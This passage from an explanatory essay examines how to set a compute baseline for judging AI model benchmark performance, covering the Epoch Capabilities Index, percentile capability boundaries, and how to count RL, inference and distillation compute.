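An intercept shows that a family is efficient but not why. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tried to replace it with the developers' design choices. They recorded the architecture and training data of 92 base models, including the shares of code, web pages and books. Where developers had not published the mixture, the team estimated it by having the model generate thousands of texts without a prompt and sorting them by type.

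They then predicted benchmark scores with decision trees, which don't assume a particular curve. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of their benchmarks. Lambada involves predicting the last word of a passage, and HumanEval consists of programming problems.

| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Log-linear fit to size and tokens | Decision trees, size and tokens only | Decision trees, with data and design added |
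|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada | 16.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU | 12.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 13.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Across all the benchmarks tested, adding information about data or design reduced the error by 3% to 28%. On GSM8K and MMLU, most of the improvement over the log-linear fit came from using a more flexible curve alone. Some of the apparent difference between developers may therefore come from fitting a curve of the wrong shape.

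The share of code in the training data was among the most useful predictors. Models trained on more than about 20 to 25% code did better on HumanEval but worse on language tasks, and 15 to 25% seemed a reasonable balance. Architectural choices unrelated to size mattered less. Liu and colleagues trained some small models to check the findings about data, and the results largely agreed.

The improvement could be smaller for a new model than in the table, because the team chose which predictors to keep by how much they reduced the error on these same 92 models. Decision trees also can't extrapolate, and the dataset has no mixture-of-experts or post-trained models, so it leaves out most of the models in current disputes. Even for the kinds of models it covers, predictions that used size, tokens, data and design missed by 3.5 to 7 points on the tests in the table, so a model that beats its prediction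 by 5 points on one benchmark isn't remarkable.

These refinements also change what a residual means. If each family has its own intercept, a lab-wide advantage goes into the intercept instead of the residual. If the baseline accounts for the data mixture, the residual no longer includes the benefit of choosing a good one. A model with separate intercepts predicts individual scores better, but whether a lab gets more from its compute than others then has to be judged from the intercept. The 809-model regression by Mertens and colleagues likewise estimates a separate effect for each developer.

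### How many benchmarks become one number

All of these methods need scores on the same tests, which is a problem over longer periods. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once their models approach 100%, and early models would have scored near zero on the new ones. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. It grew out of the work of Ho and colleagues, who assume that

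score = σ(α(C − D))

In this formula C is the model's capability, not its compute, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) reverses the log-odds transformation, so the log-odds of the score are α(C − D). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α measures how quickly scores rise with capability around that point, and it is low for benchmarks whose questions vary widely in difficulty.

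Suppose an invented easy benchmark has D = 1 and α = 2, and a hard one has D = 2.5 and α = 3. A model with a capability of 2 gets σ(2), or 88%, on the first and σ(−1.5), or 18%, on the second. A model that took only the easy benchmark and scored 88% would therefore get the same capability rating as one that took only the hard benchmark and scored 18%.

Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that brought the formula's scores as close as possible to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The method can compare models tested on old benchmarks with models tested on new ones only if enough models took both. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second must be harder, and its difficulty can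 then help to place models that never took the first.

The scores determine only relative positions. Predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same amount, or if they all double and the slopes halve. Someone therefore has to choose the scale. Ho and colleagues used a benchmark called WinoGrande to fix it, while Epoch AI's public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An index of 150 means nothing by itself, but a gap of 10 points should represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale.

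The index has changed somewhat since the paper. It now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version of the fit, which builds uncertainty into the estimates. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be rated.

Epoch AI doesn't use compute or release date to calculate the index, so a relationship between compute and capability scores can't be an artefact of how Epoch AI built the index. This makes it well suited to a compute baseline. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI says that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and that its coverage of small models is patchy. A baseline drawn from the index therefore relies heavily on open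 models.

### What the index assumes

The biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't literally true but defend it as a useful simplification, and there is decent evidence for it. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so models that are good at one kind of test are usually good at others. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

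Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on handling images as well as text.

A single rating understates specialised models the most. DeepSeek Coder 33B, built for programming, has an index of 96, while the smaller general-purpose Llama 2-13B has 106. On a plot of the index against compute, the coding model would look like a waste of training. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

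The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without adding any questions. Some scores come from developers, who may report only the favorable ones, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. It is harder to correct for developers who train their models towards popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, these models' ratings are too high, which makes the models look more efficient than they are.

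Because Epoch AI refits everything together, new results can also shift the ratings of old models. Anyone comparing two ratings should take them from the same edition of the index.

### How precise the index is

Knowing how many points extra compute adds helps in judging how precise an index rating is. Ho and colleagues estimated this within three generations of Llama models, as a step towards measuring algorithmic progress. On the paper's scale, ten times the compute added 0.41 for the first Llama models, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the public index. Ten times the compute therefore adds very roughly 9 index points, with a range from 7 to 11 across the three generations.

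Epoch AI gives each model a 90% interval, except the two that define the scale. The table shows some of these intervals from September 2026. The last column converts each interval's full width into a factor of compute, at 9 points per tenfold increase.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Width as a factor of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 | 95 |
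| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 11 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 3.6 |

The index is most precise for models between and just above its two fixed points, and least precise for the weak models of early 2023. Those models make up much of the lower end of a compute baseline, so errors in their scores tilt the whole line.

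For recent models, the intervals are narrow enough to detect a tenfold advantage in compute but often too wide to establish a twofold one. The factors in the last column are also uncertain. With the Llama 3.1 slope, the factor for Claude Fable 5 would be about 9 instead of 5, and no Llama model in that estimate was close to Claude Fable 5 in capability. Adding two models' intervals doesn't give the uncertainty in the gap between their ratings. If both models took mostly the same tests, an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty moves both ratings in the same direction, so the gap is more certain than either rating.

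## Should the baseline be the typical model or the best one?

Nearly all the curves described so far give the score of a typical model with a given amount of training compute. Models trained on poor data or carelessly tuned pull that score down. "Expected" can also mean the score a well-made model with that compute would achieve.

In an invented example, eleven models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP have these scores on a benchmark:

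22%, 28%, 31%, 34%, 37%, 40%, 42%, 45%, 49%, 55%, 61%

A new model trained with the same compute scores 52%, which is 12 points above the median of 40%. With a slope of b = 0.8, its compute multiplier is 4.0. If the baseline is instead the second-best score, 55%, the new model is 3 points short and its multiplier is 0.7. One commentator could therefore report a fourfold gain in efficiency, while another could reply that the developer hasn't yet matched earlier work by others.

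The typical model is the right baseline for asking whether a developer is more efficient than most. The best model is the right baseline for claims about copying or hidden chips, because those claims imply that known methods can't explain the result. People also tend to make these claims about models that stand out, and nearly all of those would look suspicious next to an average model.

### Fitting a curve near the top

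The best score at each level of compute tends to rise with the number of attempts, even when nobody's methods improve. Suppose scores at some level of compute follow a bell curve with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of 10 models will score about 55%, the best of 100 about 65% and the best of 1,000 about 72%. This is partly why Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, decided against using the best score to estimate what a well-made model can achieve.

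A single odd model can also set the record. A model called Benchmaxx, built on Llama 3.2-1B, scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, but they point out that several developers can usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated high score can come from overfitting to the test or from leaked questions.

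They therefore draw their capability boundary at the 98th percentile. In the bell-curve example this is about 61%, however many models there are.

Fitting a curve to a percentile requires quantile regression. Ordinary regression penalises misses equally in both directions, whereas quantile regression uses a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. For a model with score s, where the curve predicts q, the penalty is

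0.98 × (s − q) if the model is above the curve
0.02 × (q − s) if the model is below it

A model one point above the curve therefore adds 49 times as much to the total penalty as a model one point below. Suppose 5 of 100 models are above the curve. Raising the curve by a point reduces the penalty for those models by 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 and adds 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 for the rest, so the fitting program moves the curve up. Once only two models are above it, the reduction and the increase are both 1.96, and the curve stays where it is.

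The boundary has the familiar S shape:

q = y₀ + H × σ(a + b × log₁₀(C))

σ turns log-odds back into a score, as in the formula for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The floor is y₀ and the ceiling is y₀ + H, which can't exceed 100%. The slope b can't be negative, so the curve never falls as compute grows. Zhang and colleagues compared this S-curve with a flat line that ignores compute, a series of steps and a more flexible rising curve. On models released after those used for fitting, the S-curve and the flexible curve had almost the same pinball loss, about a fifth lower than the flat line's. The share of models falling below the S-curve was the closest to the intended 98%.

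### The data

Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested thousands of downloadable models on the same six benchmarks until March 2025. Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 of these results. They say they then tested about 2,400 more models, but their breakdown by base model adds up to only 1,346. The added models include newer families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS.

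Each point is a post-trained model, plotted at the pre-training compute of its base model. If fifty people fine-tune the same base model in different ways, their models form a vertical column. The boundary passes near the top of these columns, so it estimates how well a base model with a given amount of pre-training compute can perform after good post-training.

A reanalysis published on Hugging Face repeated the fits with both the released code and a separately written program. According to its *Executive summary*, the separate program's results matched the published boundaries at 10²⁴ FLOP to within 0.05 percentage points. Only 3,663 of the 4,576 leaderboard entries in the released data were usable, because the rest lacked the parameter or token counts needed to estimate compute. The reanalysis did not retest any models, so it confirms the statistics but not the underlying scores.

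### Typical and attainable scores at 10²⁴ FLOP

The reanalysis also fitted a median curve to the same models in *At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated 0.98-quantile boundary reaches 0.539 accuracy*. The table compares the two baselines. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. MATH Level 5 consists of the 1,324 hardest competition problems in the MATH test set, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*.

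| Benchmark | Typical score (median) | Attainable score (98th percentile) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 53.8% | 82.8% | 29.0 |
| BBH | 55.1% | 70.0% | 14.9 |
| MATH Level 5 | 20.6% | 53.9% | 33.3 |
| GPQA | 31.5% | 42.4% | 10.9 |
| MuSR | 42.0% | 53.5% | 11.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.8% | 56.3% | 15.5 |

A model that scored 40% on MATH Level 5 would have almost twice the typical score but still be 14 points below the boundary. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between the typical curve and the boundary is equivalent to roughly 6 to 8 times as much compute, using the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated. A model with a compute multiplier of 6 relative to the typical curve can therefore have a multiplier of about 1 relative to the boundary.

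These are raw scores, so they include lucky guesses. GPQA has four options per question, and correcting for guessing lowers its typical score to about 9% and its attainable score to 23%. The leaderboard data are sparse at 10²⁴ FLOP and end at about 10²⁵, so a few strong models could shift these values.

The wide gaps on IFEval and MATH Level 5 come largely from post-training. Zhang and colleagues compared the boundary with the scores of official base models, which were fairly close to it on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. A typical score on those two tests therefore depends heavily on how many developers in the sample did good post-training.

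Compute also predicted the boundary much better than it predicted the base models' own scores. When Zhang and colleagues arranged base models by compute, 27 to 36% of the steps up in compute led to a lower score, depending on the benchmark, compared with 5 or 6% for the post-trained boundary. They conclude that compute is a better guide to a model's potential than to its performance straight after pre-training. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the boundary, because an upper percentile of many attempts will be smoother than a series of single models even if compute affects both in the same way.

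They also reduced the six scores to a few principal components, as Ruan and colleagues had done with their own scores. The first three components accounted for about 95% of the variation between models, but only the first rose clearly with compute. A compute baseline therefore works better for general capability than for a model's particular strengths.

### Does the boundary stay put?

A boundary is useful for judging new models only if it still applies when they come out. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September, October to December, and January to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered. If the boundary had not moved, about 2% of the later models should have been above the older one.

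The reanalysis gives separate results for each period in *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR*. The table shows these results as the share of models above the boundary. The first column of figures covers the models used in the fit, averaged over the three fits. The other columns cover models from the period after the fit.

| Benchmark | Models used in the fit | July–Sept 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jan–March 2025 |
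|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.5% | 8.7% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| BBH | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.4% | 7.0% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| GPQA | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| MuSR | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On four of the six benchmarks, the old boundary still fit newer models. On MATH Level 5, too many new models exceeded it in every period. IFEval had one large jump in mid-2024 and then stabilized. Most of the difference between these two benchmarks and the other four disappeared when the reanalysis assigned models to periods at random, so the difference seems to be an effect of time.

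The rise in mathematics was uneven across compute ranges. In the last test, 17.5% of the models trained with between 2.9·10²³ and 3.7·10²³ FLOP were above the old boundary on MATH Level 5, while several other ranges had fewer than 2%. The newly tested models' best scores still stayed within the leaderboard boundary on most tasks, but some models exceeded it on MATH Level 5, mainly those trained with the most compute.

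The first column is well below 2% because the fitted line is higher than its name implies. *Capability boundaries are estimated via smoothed pinball-loss quantile regression*, another page of the reanalysis, found that the line covers about 99.4% of all models. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues round off the corner in the pinball loss to make fitting easier. With their setting, models up to about 8 points below the line still pull it upwards a little. With almost no rounding, the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP moves by as much as 4 points on one benchmark. A model 2 or 3 points above the published line might therefore be below an equally reasonable line.

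The boundary on MMLU-Pro was stable, while Mertens and colleagues found that older models needed 7.5 times as much compute to match newer ones on the same test. Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. If ordinary developers catch up with the best ones, the typical model improves while the boundary stays where it is. The studies also cover different periods, and each leaderboard test extends only a few months ahead.

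### Small models and the boundary

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a boundary that depends on a model's parameter count and release date instead of its compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. They conclude that small models can now approach the top score in mathematics, while larger models keep a clear advantage on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

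These figures overstate how much more developers now get from the same compute, because models of the same size can use very different amounts of training compute. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. A model with 13 billion parameters would take 1.6·10²³ FLOP to train on the smaller amount and 1.2·10²⁴ FLOP on the larger. Some of the rise on both benchmarks must come from longer training. This also helps explain why the MMLU-Pro boundary rose so far for a fixed size but barely moved for fixed compute. The starting values look unreliable too, because the same fit implies that a model's size made no difference to its attainable MMLU-Pro score at the start of the data, which is hard to believe.

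### What a model above the boundary can tell an outsider

Some models will be above any 98th-percentile line, so crossing it isn't remarkable in itself. Even at the actual rate of 0.6%, about 22 of the 3,663 leaderboard models exceed the boundary on a given benchmark. (How far above it a model must be to matter depends on the spread of scores and the error in each one.)

A model far above the line needs an explanation, but neither the boundary nor any other baseline can provide one. Zhang and colleagues say that a new training recipe or model design could raise the attainable score for the same compute. Many later models would then be above the old boundary, and the right response would be to fit a new one. The reanalysis adds that the share of models above the line can also rise because different model families have joined the leaderboard. In the summer of 2024, 7% of new models exceeded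 the MATH Level 5 boundary, and it is unlikely that all their developers were hiding chips.

Other evidence can sometimes narrow down the causes. Zhang and colleagues looked for leaked questions by comparing 90 models' scores on two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. All the models came out after MATH-500, but only some came out after AIME 2025, a competition held in February 2025. Only these later models could have trained on the AIME questions, so leakage should make their AIME scores higher than their MATH-500 scores would predict. Their scores were somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

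This is weak reassurance, because the test found no clear inflation but could have missed a substantial amount. To check the method, the reanalysis added an artificial shift of 0.8 in log-odds to the later models, and the method then reported a shift of 1.38. If the artificial shift simply added to the existing one, the original estimate was about 0.6, enough to raise a score from 50% to 64%.

A score below the boundary also gives an outsider no evidence that the developer did without a stronger teacher model or extra compute. The sample includes 48 variants of Phi-4, which Microsoft trained partly on text generated by other models. Where such models are near the top, the boundary already includes their gains, so a newly distilled model may score below it.

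### Whose best results?

The level of performance that counts as attainable depends on whose models are in the sample. The leaderboard consists mostly of open models, many of them variants of a few small base models. Llama 3-8B accounts for 633 entries and Mistral 7B for 288. Many of the people who submitted these variants had far fewer resources than a large lab. The top 2% of their models would be hard for another amateur to match, but a well-funded company could exceed that level with ordinary competence.

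The large base models have far fewer variants, so there have been fewer attempts to get the best performance from them. The estimated boundary may therefore be too low for models of this size, which are the ones at issue in disputes about leading labs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary could be higher than they estimate if their sample underrepresents a consistently stronger model family or recipe. They chose most of their additional models by popularity on Hugging Face, which doesn't solve this problem.

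They also fitted a boundary to leading labs' models with known compute, using GPQA Diamond scores from Epoch AI. The S-curve again fit about as well as the more flexible curve. That supports using the same shape for leading models, but the curve's height has to be fitted to those models' scores. Someone judging a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can't simply extend the leaderboard boundary, which is based on models trained with a tenth of that compute or less.

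Researchers can update a boundary without testing every new model. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to choose the most informative models across the range of compute, and recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the full testing budget. In the reanalysis, the average error was 2.2 points at that budget and 4.5 points at 5%. The smaller budget is enough to track a large rise like the one in mathematics, but it adds another couple of points of uncertainty to any single comparison.

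## Which compute belongs on the axis?

Before plotting a model's capability against its compute, we have to decide which compute to count. Leaving some out moves the model's point left, where the baseline is lower, so the model looks better than it is. For example, if a model took 4·10²⁴ FLOP to train and performs exactly at the baseline for that amount, plotting it at 10²⁴ FLOP gives it a compute multiplier of 4 instead of 1.

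This happens only if the figures for the other models are more complete. If every model on the plot were missing three quarters of its compute, the points and the line would shift left together and no residual would change. Omissions affect the residuals only to the extent that they differ between models.

### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Most of the recent growth in post-training has been in reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Until around September 2024, most language models took about 100 times as much compute to pre-train as to post-train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The ratio then began to change with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a long chain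 of thought before answering.

Epoch AI uses this change to explain why GPT-5 is better than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, at many tasks, including coding and search, even though OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute. On a plot for those tasks, GPT-5 would be above and to the left of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model because it was short of time. Doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more post-training data than OpenAI had.

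Epoch AI illustrates the saving with rough costs. Under older methods, a developer might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance after $20 million of pre-training. If cost is proportional to compute, the multiplier is 10 when the plot shows only pre-training and 202/22, or 9.2, when it shows both. So if the illustration is roughly right, uncounted post-training explains very little of GPT-5's position, and most of the gain came from using post-training compute better.

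It is also unlikely that GPT-5 looks good only because GPT-4.5 was a failure. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* drew a pre-training trend through Meta's Llama 3 models and used it to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain over GPT-4 from ten times the pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it.

Leaving RL out of the compute count matters more as RL runs grow. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was 3.75% of its pre-training compute. It also reports that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. At DeepSeek's 3.75%, counting only pre-training understates the total by a factor of 1.04. With ten times as much RL and the same pre-training,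 the factor is 1.4, and with a hundred times as much RL it is 4.75.

On a pre-training axis, models with the same base also end up in a single column. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. If so, a plot of pre-training compute would credit 18 months of improvement to no extra compute at all. (Epoch AI thinks o3 may well have come from GPT-4.1 instead, so even the column is uncertain.)

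The base model can also come from another company. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its coding model on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. For the previous version, Cursor continued Kimi K2.5's pre-training and then ran large-scale RL. Plotting these models at Kimi K2.5's compute leaves out all the compute Cursor added.

### How much reasoning training is worth

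Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the gain as a compute multiplier. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the pre-training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to calculate each reasoning model's multiplier relative to the compute of its ordinary counterpart. For o1 and GPT-4o, the multiplier was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a hard subset of GPQA. Across several pairs of models and two mathematics tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

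Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. Even at the full 20%, counting the extra compute would only reduce the multiplier from 9 to 7.5.

These estimates are shaky. Epoch AI had few models to fit, and for Anthropic it had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The curve may also be too steep, because the later GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute. If so, it gives too small a multiplier for a given rise in score, and the true gain could be larger.

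Part of the gain also comes from what the model does after training has finished.

### Compute spent when answering

A reasoning model writes many more tokens per question. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that turning on extended thinking multiplied this by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed roughly half of the gain to reasoning training and half to the longer answers. These effects multiply, so a total gain of 10 times would mean about 3.2 times from each.

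It wouldn't help to add the compute used to answer benchmark questions to the training total. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 2·10¹⁵ FLOP for an answer of 20,000 tokens, and about 2·10¹⁸ FLOP for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If the model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, that is one five-millionth of the training compute, and adding it would not visibly move the model's point on the graph. But longer answers can still raise the score a great deal.

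The two kinds of compute also differ in who pays for them and when. A developer trains a model once, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that the cost of answering recurs with use and isn't spread over more users. A model that needs 20 times as many tokens as another to reach the same score may be efficient to train but expensive to run.

A fair comparison therefore has to hold the token allowance roughly constant, or at least report it beside each score. Otherwise, the same model has a separate residual for each setting. Turning off extended thinking doesn't make a reasoning model equivalent to an ordinary one, because the benefit of its RL remains.

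### Could reinforcement learning have its own axis?

If RL compute affects capability differently from pre-training compute, a natural solution is to give it a separate axis. The baseline would then be a surface over two amounts of compute. This requires a scaling law for RL, and Khatri and colleagues propose one:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, meaning the share of attempts that are correct, and C is the RL compute. R₀ is the pass rate before RL and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (A and B have nothing to do with the coefficients in the Chinchilla formula.)

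In an invented example with B = 1, a model's pass rate starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and makes half its gain by 10,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is 28% after 2,500 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000 and 52% after 40,000. Quadrupling the compute again would add only about 6 points.

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to test the formula, mostly on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of the training set. In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the measured pass rate followed it closely. This is a good result, but the extrapolation was only twofold, compared with about 300-fold for the Delphi forecast of pre-training loss.

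The larger difficulty is that each curve holds for one model and one set of training data. In one comparison, calculating one layer of the model with more precise numbers raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, used a sixth of the 8-billion-parameter model's RL compute and still outperformed it. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) likewise concludes that the effect of RL depends both on total compute and on how the base model interacts with the training problems. So two labs could use the same amount of RL compute and have quite different expected scores.

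A later study goes some way towards joining the two axes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games, then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. They chose chess because the models could be small enough to try 36 combinations of pre-training and RL. Most of their runs were too short to show where the pass rate would level off, and without that the ceiling A is largely guesswork. They therefore used a straight line for the part of the curve they could see:

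R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the loss after pre-training, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pre-training tokens and C is again RL compute. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term gives the pass rate at C_ref, and a lower loss predicts a higher pass rate almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). The second term gives the effect of using more or less RL compute than C_ref. Each tenfold increase in C adds g, which is larger for models pre-trained on more tokens.

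A model with little pre-training gains less from the same amount of RL, so one FLOP of RL isn't worth a fixed number of FLOP of pre-training. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a one-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints taken between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pre-training.

They also used the formula to estimate the best split of a compute budget between pre-training and RL. RL's share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. At those shares, a pre-training figure understates total compute by a factor of 1.25 to 1.4, which is small by the standards of most baselines. The same shares may not hold for a leading lab's models, which are more than a thousand times larger.

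The result also depends on the measure of success. RL consistently improved the chess models' chance of solving a puzzle on a single attempt. For the larger models, it barely changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so an RL-trained model would have a smaller residual on that measure.

A second axis seems workable for a lab studying its own models, but the data for comparing labs don't yet exist. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says there is too little public information on post-training compute to work out even a growth trend. Labs would also have to agree on what to count, because RL uses compute to generate attempts, to update the model and sometimes to run a second model that scores the attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the scoring explicitly. Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, while Shen and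 colleagues use FLOP. These units aren't interchangeable because chips typically do fewer useful operations per hour in RL than in pre-training.

### Teachers and synthetic data

Distillation can produce a much larger gap. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to write about 800,000 worked examples and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that these distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH.

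The table gives Epoch AI's figures for four of these models and their teacher. The last column shows the compute needed to train on R1's examples. I calculated it with the 6ND rule from Epoch AI's estimate of 4 billion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA | Compute to train on R1's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% | 7.7·10²⁰ FLOP |
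| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% | 3.4·10²⁰ FLOP |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% | 1.7·10²⁰ FLOP |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% | 3.6·10¹⁹ FLOP |

The 7-billion-parameter model is less than 5 points behind its teacher on MATH but 22 points behind on GPQA. This helps explain why the compute saving looks so much larger on MATH. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, probably less than tenfold.

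A pre-training figure leaves out three amounts of compute. For the 32-billion-parameter model, training on the examples took about 8·10²⁰ FLOP. Generating them took about 3·10²⁰ (2 FLOP × 37 billion parameters × 4 billion tokens), plus whatever compute DeepSeek used on examples it discarded. Training R1, the teacher, took about 4·10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly 4,000 times as much as the other two together. Including the teacher's training compute therefore changes a plot greatly, while including the synthetic data hardly changes it.

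Including all of the teacher's compute would put every distilled model to the right of R1, because each model's total would be R1's compute plus its own. They all score lower than R1, so they would all look wasteful. Adding R1's full compute to each distilled model's total would also count the same compute several times, because DeepSeek had to train R1 only once for all of them.

Whether to count the teacher model's compute depends on the claim. It doesn't belong on the axis if the claim is that a developer with access to a strong teacher can train a good model with little compute of their own. It should be included if the claim is that the developer's methods would produce the same model without a teacher for that little compute, because leaving it out makes the claim look true when it may not be.

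It can be hard to decide which compute counts as the teacher's. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 was partly distilled from a version of R1 built on an older model, V2.5. Web pages now also contain AI-generated text, so a developer can train on some of another model's output without intending to.

A few developers try to avoid this. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters, trained on 33.55 trillion tokens. Microsoft AI used no synthetic data in the main pre-training phase, tried to remove AI-generated text from its sources and did not distil from other companies' models. The 6ND rule gives about 7·10²⁴ FLOP, with no outside teacher's training compute left out. This figure still omits the RL, in which Microsoft AI trained three specialist models before combining their abilities into one. A full count would include all three, because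 each contributed to the final model.

### Experiments and discarded runs

Before its final training run, a developer tests ideas at smaller scales and trains models it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research and development spending on compute went to the final runs of released models.

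| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total relative to final runs |
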